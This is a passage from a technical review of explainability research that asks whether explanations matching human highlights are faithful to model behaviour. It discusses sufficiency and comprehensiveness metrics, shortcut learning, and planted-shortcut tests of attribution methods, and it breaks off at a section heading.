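A plausible method can be faithful on average even if its most plausible explanations aren't its most faithful ones. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether more plausible explanations on e-SNLI were also more faithful. They kept only the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. An explanation's win rate is the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that it beat on this test. For each of three language models, the correlation between win rate and IoU with human highlights was between −0.04 and 0.04.

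With about 400 examples per model, the study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.14 or more. The measure of faithfulness is also unstable, which could hide a real correlation. For another model, Llama-3.2, the average win rate of attention weights on e-SNLI was 86% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words, but 43% when they replaced them with words from other texts.

Poor accuracy might also explain the result, because a model that can't do the task uses little of the evidence people use. Mistral-7B, one of the models Fayyaz and colleagues tested, got only 31% of e-SNLI pairs right before training, and hiding the entire input never changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty's method requires no training on the task, so their models may have had the same problem.

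Explanations that match human highlights better can seem more or less faithful depending on how researchers measure faithfulness. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases matched human highlights better than single words did. They also did best in 7 of 12 comparisons on sufficiency, which measures how well the prediction holds up when the model sees only the explanation. But they never came first on comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of removing the explanation. More generally, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

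Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa to detect biased news sentences, then compared them. They found no consistent relation between how well a model's attention matched experts' highlights and how much of its behaviour they could recover from 30 of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. But the second measure shows whether a model's computation is concentrated in a few heads, not whether the model relied on the highlighted words. A model could spread its computation across hundreds of heads and still rely on exactly those words.

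*LExT* (2025) found a closer link between plausibility and faithfulness in written explanations of answers to medical questions. Llama and Gemma scored high on both, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron scored low on both. However, more capable models may do better on both measures even if the plausibility of a given explanation is no guide to its faithfulness.

A stronger test is to raise overlap deliberately and see whether the model changes too. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* with pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds. They added clues to the label, such as a coloured square in the corner, and used the outline of the clothing as the reference. Two training objectives that pushed the model's explanations towards the clothing raised the share of the explanation inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average. However, accuracy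 on images where the clue no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on pictures of the clothing alone improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, although it increased the overlap less.

In one case, combining several training objectives made the model rely more on the clothing and less on the square. Its explanations also moved towards the clothing, but they became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had changed more than the model had.

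### Explanations that nobody understands

An explanation can be faithful without being useful. A complete list of a network's calculations would be perfectly faithful, but no judge or doctor could use it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation is useful only if people can understand it, and that they can understand it only if it is plausible, meaning that it fits human intuition.

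The first step is convincing, but the second isn't, because people can understand an explanation that conflicts with their intuitions. If an explanation of the film review marked "Iran", a word no annotator would have marked, it would be useful partly because it was unexpected, and a developer would understand what had gone wrong. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, users who understand how a model reached its decision can judge for themselves whether its reasons were good.

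Usefulness therefore has to be tested separately. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared how faithful image attribution methods were with how much they helped people in three practical settings. The two were weakly, and possibly negatively, related, so making a method more faithful won't necessarily make it more helpful. The study measured help directly rather than overlap with human highlights, so it gives no reason to use overlap as a substitute for measuring faithfulness or usefulness.

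Human highlights can still guide the form of an explanation. People tend to mark whole words and short phrases, and a method that presents its results the same way will probably be easier to read. The method can do this without favouring the words that people chose.

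## Whether human rationales are sufficient and comprehensive for trained models

If people's highlights contain the evidence for a label, a trained model should be able to predict the label from those words alone and should struggle without them. DeYoung and colleagues treated the first claim as true by definition. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested both claims with metrics that researchers had mostly applied to model rationales. A model rationale identical to a human one would get the same scores on these tests, so if the human rationale scores badly, no explanation can both match it perfectly and score well on faithfulness.

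### How the two metrics work

Both metrics start with the label that the model predicts from the full text. They compare the model's confidence in that label before and after someone deletes part of the text:

- sufficiency = 1 − max(0, confidence on the full text − confidence on the rationale alone)
- comprehensiveness = max(0, confidence on the full text − confidence on the text without the rationale)

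Carton and colleagues' sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, sufficiency is the fall in the model's confidence, so lower is better. Scores in ERASER can also be negative, when a model becomes more confident after losing part of the text. Carton and colleagues count these cases as no change, and they found that this made little practical difference.

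A highlight can do well on one metric and badly on the other. Suppose that either "dull from start" or "I fell asleep" is enough for a model to classify the film review as negative. If an annotator marks only the first phrase, the rationale will have a sufficiency near 1 and a comprehensiveness near 0.

### Six datasets and four types of model

Carton and colleagues used six datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Average share marked | Meant to include all the evidence |
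|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Finding personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 52 | 19% | Yes |
| SST | Sentiment of film-review snippets | 19 | 35% | Yes |
| Movie reviews | Sentiment of full reviews | 774 | 11% | No |
| MultiRC | Reading questions | 322 | 23% | Yes |
| FEVER | Checking claims | 321 | 24% | No |
| e-SNLI | Sentence pairs | 21 | 25% | Yes |

Carton and colleagues derived the SST snippets from people's sentiment ratings of every phrase in each sentence, not from direct highlighting. They kept the phrases whose sentiment was stronger than that of any of their parts.

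They trained four types of model on each dataset: logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older neural network that reads a text word by word) and RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate on every dataset, but human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six. Comprehensiveness, by contrast, was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and very low for those two methods.

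Asking annotators to mark all the evidence didn't reliably produce more comprehensive rationales. For RoBERTa, the movie review rationales had the second-highest comprehensiveness of the six datasets, although their annotators weren't asked to mark everything.

### Adjusting for the model's answer to an empty text

Differences in confidence could produce both of these patterns, even if all the models used the highlighted words equally well. Suppose a logistic regression gives its predicted label a probability of 0.60 on the full text and 0.50 on no text. An empty rationale then has a sufficiency of 0.90, because removing all the text lowers the probability by only 0.10. For the same reason, comprehensiveness can hardly rise above 0.10. If RoBERTa's corresponding probabilities are 0.99 and 0.50, an empty rationale has a sufficiency of only 0.51, and comprehensiveness can reach about 0.49.

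Carton and colleagues therefore rescale both metrics using the model's confidence on an empty input:

- normalized sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty rationale) / (1 − sufficiency of an empty rationale)
- normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / comprehensiveness of a rationale that covers the whole text

For example, suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 on the full text, 0.75 on the rationale alone, 0.60 on the rest of the text and 0.45 on an empty input. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.80, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. An empty rationale would have a sufficiency of 0.50, and a rationale covering the whole text would have a comprehensiveness of 0.50. Normalized sufficiency is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, and normalized comprehensiveness is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. This means the rationale alone preserves 60% of the 0.50 confidence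 gained from the full text, and deleting the rationale removes 70% of that gain. The raw scores made the rationale look much more sufficient than comprehensive.

After normalization, the weaker models no longer tended to have higher sufficiency.

Normalization also changed the comparison between labels. In WikiAttack, annotators marked attacks, so they highlighted about 35% of the words in comments with an attack but under 5% in comments without one. Before normalization, the nearly empty rationales for harmless comments had higher sufficiency than those for attacks, because RoBERTa predicts that a comment is harmless unless something in it suggests otherwise. After normalization, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty input.

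On FEVER, deleting the evidence had more effect when the model had predicted that a claim was false. A model's default answer can cause such a gap. If a model gives "supported" a probability of 0.80 on an empty input, deleting the evidence can lower the probability of a fully confident "supported" by about 0.20 and that of a fully confident "refuted" by about 0.80. Normalization removed most of the gap on FEVER but didn't remove the gaps on movie reviews and MultiRC, where rationales were more comprehensive for negative reviews and wrong answers.

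The adjustment is unreliable when the full text adds little to the model's confidence. If confidence is 0.60 on the full text, 0.54 without the rationale and 0.55 on an empty input, comprehensiveness is only 0.06. Dividing that by the 0.05 the full text adds gives 1.2, which the formula caps at a perfect score of 1. Carton and colleagues had this problem with logistic regression on SST. The model's probabilities were often between 0.5 and 0.7, and the human rationales seemed extremely comprehensive.

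Normalization also doesn't account for how many words a model relies on. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares two simple models that add up the weights of four features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1 when all four features are present and 0 when none are, so normalizing by the empty input changes nothing. But if an annotator can mark only one feature, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reach at most 0.4 for the first model and 0.7 for the second. The limit is lower for the first model because it spreads its reliance more widely, not because the annotator chose badly.

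The highest achievable score also differs between trained language models. Edin and colleagues studied a version of the sufficiency and comprehensiveness metrics that removes words one at a time and averages the changes in output. On the same dataset, the highest score that any ranking of the words could achieve averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each score between the worst and best possible for that model and text. Human rationales could be rescaled similarly, by comparing each highlight with the worst and best sets of the same number of words.

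A model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can depend on when its training stops. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency of the FEVER rationales kept changing. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness and accuracy peaked at different times. Small differences between two models on these metrics may therefore come from when each model's training stopped.

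### Accuracy on the highlighted words alone

A fall in confidence doesn't always change a model's answer, so Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy. They compared RoBERTa trained and tested on full texts with the same model tested on only the highlighted words, and with a model both trained and tested on highlighted words.

Full texts were expected to give the best accuracy, but at least one of the alternatives did better on every dataset except SST and WikiAttack, four of the six. Training on highlights helped most on e-SNLI. A model trained on full sentences became much less accurate when given only the highlighted words, but a model trained on highlighted words did better than the one that used full texts.

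Sufficiency was a poor predictor of how switching to highlights at test time affected accuracy. Human rationales had almost the same sufficiency on MultiRC (0.85) and SST, but the switch raised accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST.

This can happen because sufficiency measures whether the model keeps its original answer, even if that answer was wrong. Suppose RoBERTa reads a full passage and wrongly answers "true" with probability 0.80. When it sees only the highlighted sentences, that probability falls to 0.10, so it now correctly answers "false". The sufficiency of the highlights is still only 1 − (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30.

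Carton and colleagues argue from the accuracy gains that a system that learned to highlight exactly as people do could make a classifier more accurate on most of these datasets. But human highlights can reveal the label, either because of annotation rules, as with e-SNLI's neutral pairs, or because people mark only the evidence for one verdict. A system would have to work out the verdict of a new film review before it could highlight only the evidence for that verdict.

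The gain on MultiRC is more convincing because the highlights can't reveal the label. They belong to the question rather than to a particular answer, so the same sentences are marked whether the proposed answer is true or false. RoBERTa probably did better because its input contained less irrelevant text.

### Redundant, irrelevant and interdependent words

Neither metric penalizes unnecessary highlighting. An annotator who marks the entire text gets perfect sufficiency and the highest possible comprehensiveness. To find out what the highlights contain, Carton and colleagues moved random words from them back into the rest of the text, in steps of 5%, and recalculated both normalized metrics at each step. They called the resulting plots fidelity curves.

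A simple example shows how the curves separate different kinds of highlights. Suppose a rationale starts with a score of 1 on both metrics, and one randomly chosen word moves from the rationale to the rest of the text:

| How the model uses the marked words | New sufficiency | New comprehensiveness | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words, and either is enough | 1 | 0 | Redundancy |
| Two words that work only together | 0 | 1 | Dependency |
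| Two words that each add half of the confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | Brevity |
| Ten words, of which only one matters | 0.9 on average | 0.9 on average | Irrelevance |

If a rationale contains "dull" and "tedious", moving one adjective to the rest of the text has little effect on sufficiency. But comprehensiveness drops sharply, because that adjective is enough for the model to recognise a negative review. If the rationale contains "not" and "worth", separating the two words makes it insufficient, and the word that moved doesn't help the model much on its own.

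On movie reviews, SST and WikiAttack, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell quickly, which suggests that the highlights contain redundant words. On e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness mostly fell slowly, which would be expected if the highlighted words depended on one another. Such dependence makes sense for MultiRC, whose questions require information from several sentences. Highlight length doesn't explain the difference, since each group includes short and long highlights.

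On FEVER, both metrics fell quickly. Carton and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant words, but by their own criteria a quick fall indicates brevity, and irrelevant words would have made both metrics fall slowly.

When human highlights are redundant, an explanation that marks only half of the highlighted words can be as sufficient as the full highlight, yet its token F1 is 0.67.

### Whether the annotator, the model or the metric is at fault

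A low score can mean that the annotator left out evidence, that the model never learned to use it, or that the metric gave the model text too unnatural to interpret. Carton and colleagues give four examples of misleading or poor scores:

| Dataset | Text | Human highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | A passage about the Puff Daddy album *No Way Out*, with a claim that it came out in 1997 | Leaves out the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
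| WikiAttack | An angry comment with two personal attacks | Includes only one attack | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| e-SNLI | A man sits on a couch; the man is laying down on it | "sits" and "laying" | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| WikiAttack | A friendly comment ending "have a good one" | Nothing | 0.971 | 0 |

Carton and colleagues attribute the first two results to annotator error and the others to the metric. The angry comment is the clearest example of annotator error. The instructions were to mark every attack, but the annotator missed one, and it was enough to keep the model's confidence nearly as high as before.

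The missing album title probably explains only part of the low score in the first example. A sufficiency of 0.005 means that the model's confidence in its original answer fell by 0.995. Since FEVER has only two labels here, the model must have given almost all of its probability to the opposite answer. Without the title, a careful reader might be unsure what came out in 1997, but would have no reason to be sure the original answer was wrong. The model, or the incomplete text it received, is therefore also partly responsible for the score.

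In the e-SNLI example, most people would choose "sits" and "laying" because a man can't do both at once. Carton and colleagues suggest that the model hadn't learned this rule. But deleting the two words sharply lowered its confidence, so it clearly used them when they appeared in full sentences. The more likely problem is that its training data contained no pairs of one-word sentences.

The friendly comment shows why the raw scores need normalizing. The annotator was right to mark nothing, and the sufficiency is 0.971 only because the model tends to classify comments as harmless. Normalized sufficiency is 0 for an empty highlight, which corrects the misleadingly high score but also gives a correct annotation the worst possible score. Neither version of the metric accounts for cases where the evidence is the absence of an attack.

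Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why unnatural inputs distort these metrics. Suppose someone trains a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests it by replacing each word with a special mask token. The model never saw that token while learning the task, so its answer depends largely on factors such as its random starting weights. The measured change in confidence therefore partly reflects those factors, not only what the model learned about the word. The same objection applies to Carton and colleagues' normalization, because an empty input is also unlike anything in the training data.

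Hase and colleagues address this problem by training models on incomplete texts as well as full ones. They add a second copy of each training text that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random, with the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets but made the models much more robust to missing words. Choosing words at random has an advantage over training on human highlights, since the selection can't reveal the label.

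This training could help identify the cause of a low sufficiency score. If the score rises after the model has been trained on fragments, unnatural text was probably the problem. If it stays low, researchers could show the highlighted words to someone who hasn't seen the full text. If that person can work out the label, the problem is probably in the model; otherwise, it is probably in the annotator's highlighting. These conclusions would apply to the retrained model, though, which may use evidence differently from the original.

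Words can be partly hidden instead of removed. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes metrics that randomly set some of the numbers representing a word to zero, keeping more for words with higher importance scores. For an ordinary human highlight, where each word is either marked or not, this is the same as removing whole words, but it could help with soft rationales. In a test of sufficiency, for example, a word marked by two of three annotators would keep about two thirds of its numbers.

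### Whether sufficiency identifies useful rationales

If sufficiency measures how informative a human rationale is, models should learn more from rationales that score well. Kamp and colleagues tested this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* by training four small language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on six datasets, with three training runs per model on each dataset. Four of the datasets were SST, e-SNLI, HateXplain and a collection of arguments about topics such as the minimum wage. In the other two, the task was to detect a type of name or grammatical phrase, and that name or phrase served as the rationale.

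Kamp and colleagues took a model's confidence in the correct label given the full text and subtracted its confidence given only the rationale. They call the difference contextual impact because it shows how much the surrounding words add. A low value means the rationale is sufficient. Overall, contextual impact was positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, which was often more confident in the correct label given only the rationale. Deleting the surrounding words and masking them gave similar results, with correlations of 0.94 for BERT and 0.83 for Pythia.

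The researchers expected better predictions on texts with more sufficient rationales but often found the opposite. When classifying arguments on topics it hadn't seen in training, a BERT model trained to attend to the rationales was right on 95% of the texts in the top tenth for contextual impact but only 33% of those in the bottom tenth. On HateXplain, the figures were 69% and 54%.

Much of this pattern may result from the formula. With two labels, a contextual impact above 0.50 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.50 on the full text, and so predicts correctly. An impact below −0.50 is possible only if it predicts incorrectly. Kamp and colleagues found the same thresholds in their argument data. The rule doesn't apply exactly here, because the figures of 95% and 33% come from the attention-trained model and contextual impact comes from the ordinary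 one. But the two models probably agree on most texts.

In the MultiRC example above, the highlights corrected a wrong answer. The probability of the correct answer rose from 0.20 on the full passage to 0.90 on the highlights, so contextual impact is −0.70. A value this low can mean that the rationale is excellent and that the model got the full passage wrong. Carton and colleagues' formula gives the same rationale a poor sufficiency of 0.30 because it uses the probability of the predicted label instead of the correct one. Researchers need to state which label they use, since the choice can reverse the result.

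Kamp and colleagues' training experiments are a better test of whether sufficient rationales are useful. The researchers penalized each model when the attention weights in its last layer differed from the human highlights. Across 14 versions of the tasks, the penalty raised average classification F1 in 6 to 8, depending on the model. BERT gained most on the arguments about new topics, where its F1 rose 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79. None of the other three models improved on that task.

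For BERT, datasets with more sufficient rationales tended to show larger gains, but the correlation was only −0.49 across six datasets and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.33). The other models showed little or no relation. Learning from the highlights didn't make them more sufficient, and contextual impact moved further from zero or became more variable.

### Highlights in cancer reports

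*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used far more expert highlights than most earlier studies: 99,125, supporting the diagnosis of where a cancer began, in a set of 128,649 pathology reports from three US cancer registries. Specialists had checked a sample of reports that software had already coded. When they disagreed with the software's diagnosis, they corrected it and highlighted the words that supported the correction. The highlights therefore come from reports the software got wrong, which may be harder than average.

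The researchers trained two versions of Clinical Longformer, a language model for long medical texts, to choose among 69 cancer sites. One was the standard model and the other had an added mechanism for attending to phrases. The standard model reached 88.5% accuracy when trained on 87,252 reports. Adding 96,679 highlights as extra training examples raised this to 88.8%, while adding the same number of new reports raised it to 90.3%. For improving accuracy, labelling more reports therefore seems a better use of specialists' time than highlighting them.

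Selecting highlights by sufficiency didn't consistently help. Metzner and colleagues used the same formula as Carton and colleagues and tried two cut-offs. The table shows macro F1, which gives every cancer site equal weight:

| Highlights added to the reports | Standard model | Phrase-attention model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| All 96,679 | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| Sufficiency above 0.2 | 0.586 | 0.620 |
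| Sufficiency above 0.817 | 0.580 | 0.610 |

The looser cut-off removed only 2.6% of the highlights, so removing them probably does not explain the standard model's improvement from 0.571 to 0.586, which could be ordinary variation between training runs. The stricter cut-off removed 16% and gave worse results than the looser one for both models. The effects of selection were even less consistent when the researchers added only a few hundred highlights for common cancers.

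They also tested how much the models could learn without the highlights. They trained separate models on only the highlighted words, only the remaining text, or full reports, and tested all of them on 22,012 full reports:

| Training text | Accuracy, standard model | Macro F1, standard model | Accuracy, phrase-attention model | Macro F1, phrase-attention model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights only | 80.1% | 0.437 | 78.0% | 0.426 |
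| Reports without highlights | 88.1% | 0.553 | 90.0% | 0.579 |
| Full reports | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |

The highlights averaged 14 words and covered about 4% of each report, so an accuracy near 80% shows that they were highly informative. Always guessing breast cancer, the most common diagnosis, would be right 26% of the time. The comparison is also somewhat biased against the highlights, because the model was trained on a few words at a time but tested on reports of more than 500 words. Carton and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using highlights for both training and testing.

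Removing the highlights from the training reports lowered the standard model's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and the other model's by almost nothing. The researchers had deleted every exact repetition of a highlighted passage, so the remaining evidence must have been in differently worded text. It may include restatements of the diagnosis, other medical details, or shortcuts that no specialist would accept as reasons. The highlights mattered more for rare cancers, which explains why macro F1 fell further than accuracy.

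This experiment shows that the highlights weren't necessary for learning the task, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on full reports relied on them. Comprehensiveness tests that more directly. Its scores were lower than in Carton and colleagues' study, while sufficiency scores were similar. A model could therefore base a correct diagnosis on the other 96% of a report, and a faithful explanation of that diagnosis might not include any of the words the specialist highlighted.

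## Why a faithful explanation of a shortcut should differ from human rationales

When a model relies on text outside the human highlights, that text may be good evidence that the annotator left unmarked, or it may be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't a reason for it. If the model used a shortcut, a faithful explanation has to include it, even though people looking for real evidence would mark something else.

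Natural language inference is a well-documented case. Deciding how a hypothesis relates to a premise should require reading the premise, but *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple classifier could label a large share of pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) tested a small language model on SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI. The model labelled 69.4% of pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences, compared with about 33% for guessing.

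This probably happens because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label and fell into habits of wording. For a hypothesis-only model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest signs of contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar patterns in pairs that language models produced.

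Suppose the premise is that a woman is talking to two men, and the hypothesis is "Nobody is talking." An annotator might mark "talking" in the premise and "Nobody" in the hypothesis. If a model has learned only that "nobody" goes with contradiction, a faithful explanation would mark that word alone, which gives a token F1 of 0.67 against the annotator's rationale. Overlap can therefore be fairly high even when the model ignores the premise.

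A model doesn't necessarily use a pattern just because it appears in the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this for ten patterns in MNLI, another inference dataset. They had GPT-4o rewrite sentence pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, then measured how much a model's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it raised the odds of contradiction tenfold. The correct explanation for a sentence pair may therefore differ between BERT and RoBERTa, even though the human rationale is the same.

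### One low score, two possible causes

Suppose a film review reads, "Another Carl Venner film, and a painfully slow one." Venner is an invented actor whose films mostly got bad reviews in the training data. An annotator marks "painfully slow". The model may have relied on those words or on the actor's name, and the explanation may report either one:

| Words the model used | Words the explanation marks | Faithful? | Token F1 with the annotator |
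|---|---|---|---|
| "painfully slow" | "painfully slow" | Yes | 1 |
| "painfully slow" | "Carl Venner" | No | 0 |
| "Carl Venner" | "Carl Venner" | Yes | 0 |
| "Carl Venner" | "painfully slow" | No | 1 |

The score depends only on which words the explanation marks. A developer who gets a score of 0 should replace the explanation method if the model used "painfully slow", but should fix the model if it used the actor's name. Changing the name and checking whether the prediction also changes would help the developer decide which to do, and doesn't require an annotator.

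Real cases are often less clear, because people can disagree about what counts as a good reason. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) studies words that matter a lot to a classifier but look unintuitive to people. It uses a language model to suggest why such a word might be predictive, then tests the suggestion on data. Someone inventing a review might, for example, name the city because they can't describe the room. "Chicago" would then be a real sign of deception that annotators don't know to look for, and low overlap between the model's explanation and the human rationale would reflect a gap in the rationale.

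Ratings written into reviews are another borderline case. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which BERT classifiers learned to largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contained a phrase like "3 out of 10". Many annotators would reasonably highlight that phrase, but a developer who wants a model that can judge the prose would call relying on it a shortcut. An explanation can therefore match human rationales closely and still expose a fault in the model.

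### When an imitation outscores the correct explanation

Suppose people's highlights have an average token F1 of 0.75 with one another. A model uses the same evidence as people on 60% of texts and relies entirely on shortcut words on the other 40%. Researchers compare two explanation methods for this model:

- A perfectly faithful method matches people as well as they match one another on 60% of texts, and not at all on the rest. Its average F1 is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.45.
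- A method that imitates human highlights, whatever the model did, scores 0.75 on every text.

The imitation wins by 0.30, although it is wrong about the model on 40% of texts and the other method is never wrong. More generally, if *s* is the share of texts on which the model uses the shortcut, *h* is the faithful method's overlap with people on the other texts and *c* is its overlap on the shortcut texts, then:

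faithful method's score = (1 − s) × h + s × c

An imitation that scores only 0.60 still beats the faithful method once the model uses the shortcut on more than 20% of texts, assuming *h* is 0.75 and *c* is 0. The gap is smaller if people also mark some of the shortcut words. With *c* at 0.67, as in the "Nobody" example, the faithful method scores 0.72, and the shortcut hardly affects the average.

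A score of 0.45 could come from the faithful method here or from a poor method applied to a model with no shortcut. The scores of individual texts help a little to distinguish the two, because the faithful method's scores would cluster around 0.75 and 0 instead of 0.45. But a method that works on 60% of texts and fails on the rest would produce the same clusters.

If the developer retrained the model to use human-like evidence throughout, the faithful method's score would rise from 0.45 to 0.75. The imitation's score would stay at 0.75, so the developer couldn't use it to detect the shortcut or its removal.

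### Planted words in text

Researchers can test explanation methods by planting a shortcut themselves and checking which methods mark it. Bastings and colleagues argue that this is better than assuming what a correct explanation looks like. Earlier studies used human reasoning, gradients or changes in predicted probability as the standard, and they recommended different methods.

They added invented tokens to film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB and to Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Each token or combination of tokens determined the label of the text:

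- With a single token, "#0" meant one label and "#1" the other.
- With a token in context, "#0" and "#1" determined the label only if a third invented token was also present.
- With an ordered pair, both "#0" and "#1" appeared, and whichever came first determined the label.

These altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a model couldn't predict the label from that token alone.

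They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On new texts containing it, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points. The shortcut tokens therefore almost certainly decided the label on the altered texts.

The table shows precision on IMDB reviews, which is the share of a method's top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues used only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network.

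| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

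Gradient length, the simplest of these methods, measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in a token's representation. It was the best choice for BERT but found only about half of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Input×Gradient was perfect on the LSTM's single-token shortcuts but did poorly on BERT. A method that works on one model or one simple shortcut may therefore fail on another.

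Minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Integrated Gradients compares a text with an uninformative baseline. On IMDB's single-token shortcut, its precision for BERT was 0.99 when the baseline was mask tokens and 0.28 when it was padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long. Averaging the gradient's components instead of measuring its length cut precision for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all the datasets, presumably because positive and negative components cancel out. Each result comes from a single training run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

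Annotators asked to highlight evidence of a reviewer's opinion would not highlight "#0". On these altered reviews, the most accurate explanation of BERT would therefore have a token F1 near 0 against human highlights, while a method that wrongly marked "dull" or "brilliant" would score well.

### Planted marks in images

A method can also mark a planted signal that the model ignores, because the signal stands out. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested for such false alarms in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays (for estimating bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

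They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%. They then compared each method's map with an ideal map that marked only the signal, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. These are the results for the tag:

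| Method | Bone age: model uses the tag | Bone age: model ignores it | Dogs: model uses the tag | Dogs: model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the methods marked the tag almost as clearly when the model ignored it as when the model used it, and the plain gradient marked it more clearly when the model ignored it. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about the model. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, also found that some widely used methods were prone to such false positives.

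This also weakens the evidence from planted words. A method that marked any unfamiliar token would get perfect precision on a single-token shortcut, even if it ignored the model. Planted-shortcut tests therefore need a second model that receives the same signal but doesn't use it.

A faithful explanation can also reveal a shortcut only in inputs that contain it. If only some hospitals put tags on their X-rays, a model that relies on tags may use the bones in all the other images, and its explanations there may match a doctor's marks. Adebayo and colleagues took models that did and didn't use the tag and compared their maps for untagged images. They conclude that the maps wouldn't alert a user who didn't already know about the tag. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their own scale. The maps did differ, but a user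 wouldn't normally have a sound model's maps for comparison.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, the median was 3 among people who hadn't been warned about shortcuts, which is still not a rejection. Among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only for those using TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts nobody has named.

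All the attribution methods had trouble revealing the model's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. An attribution map can show that the background matters, but not whether the model is using its blur or its contents.

### Shortcuts that are harder to find

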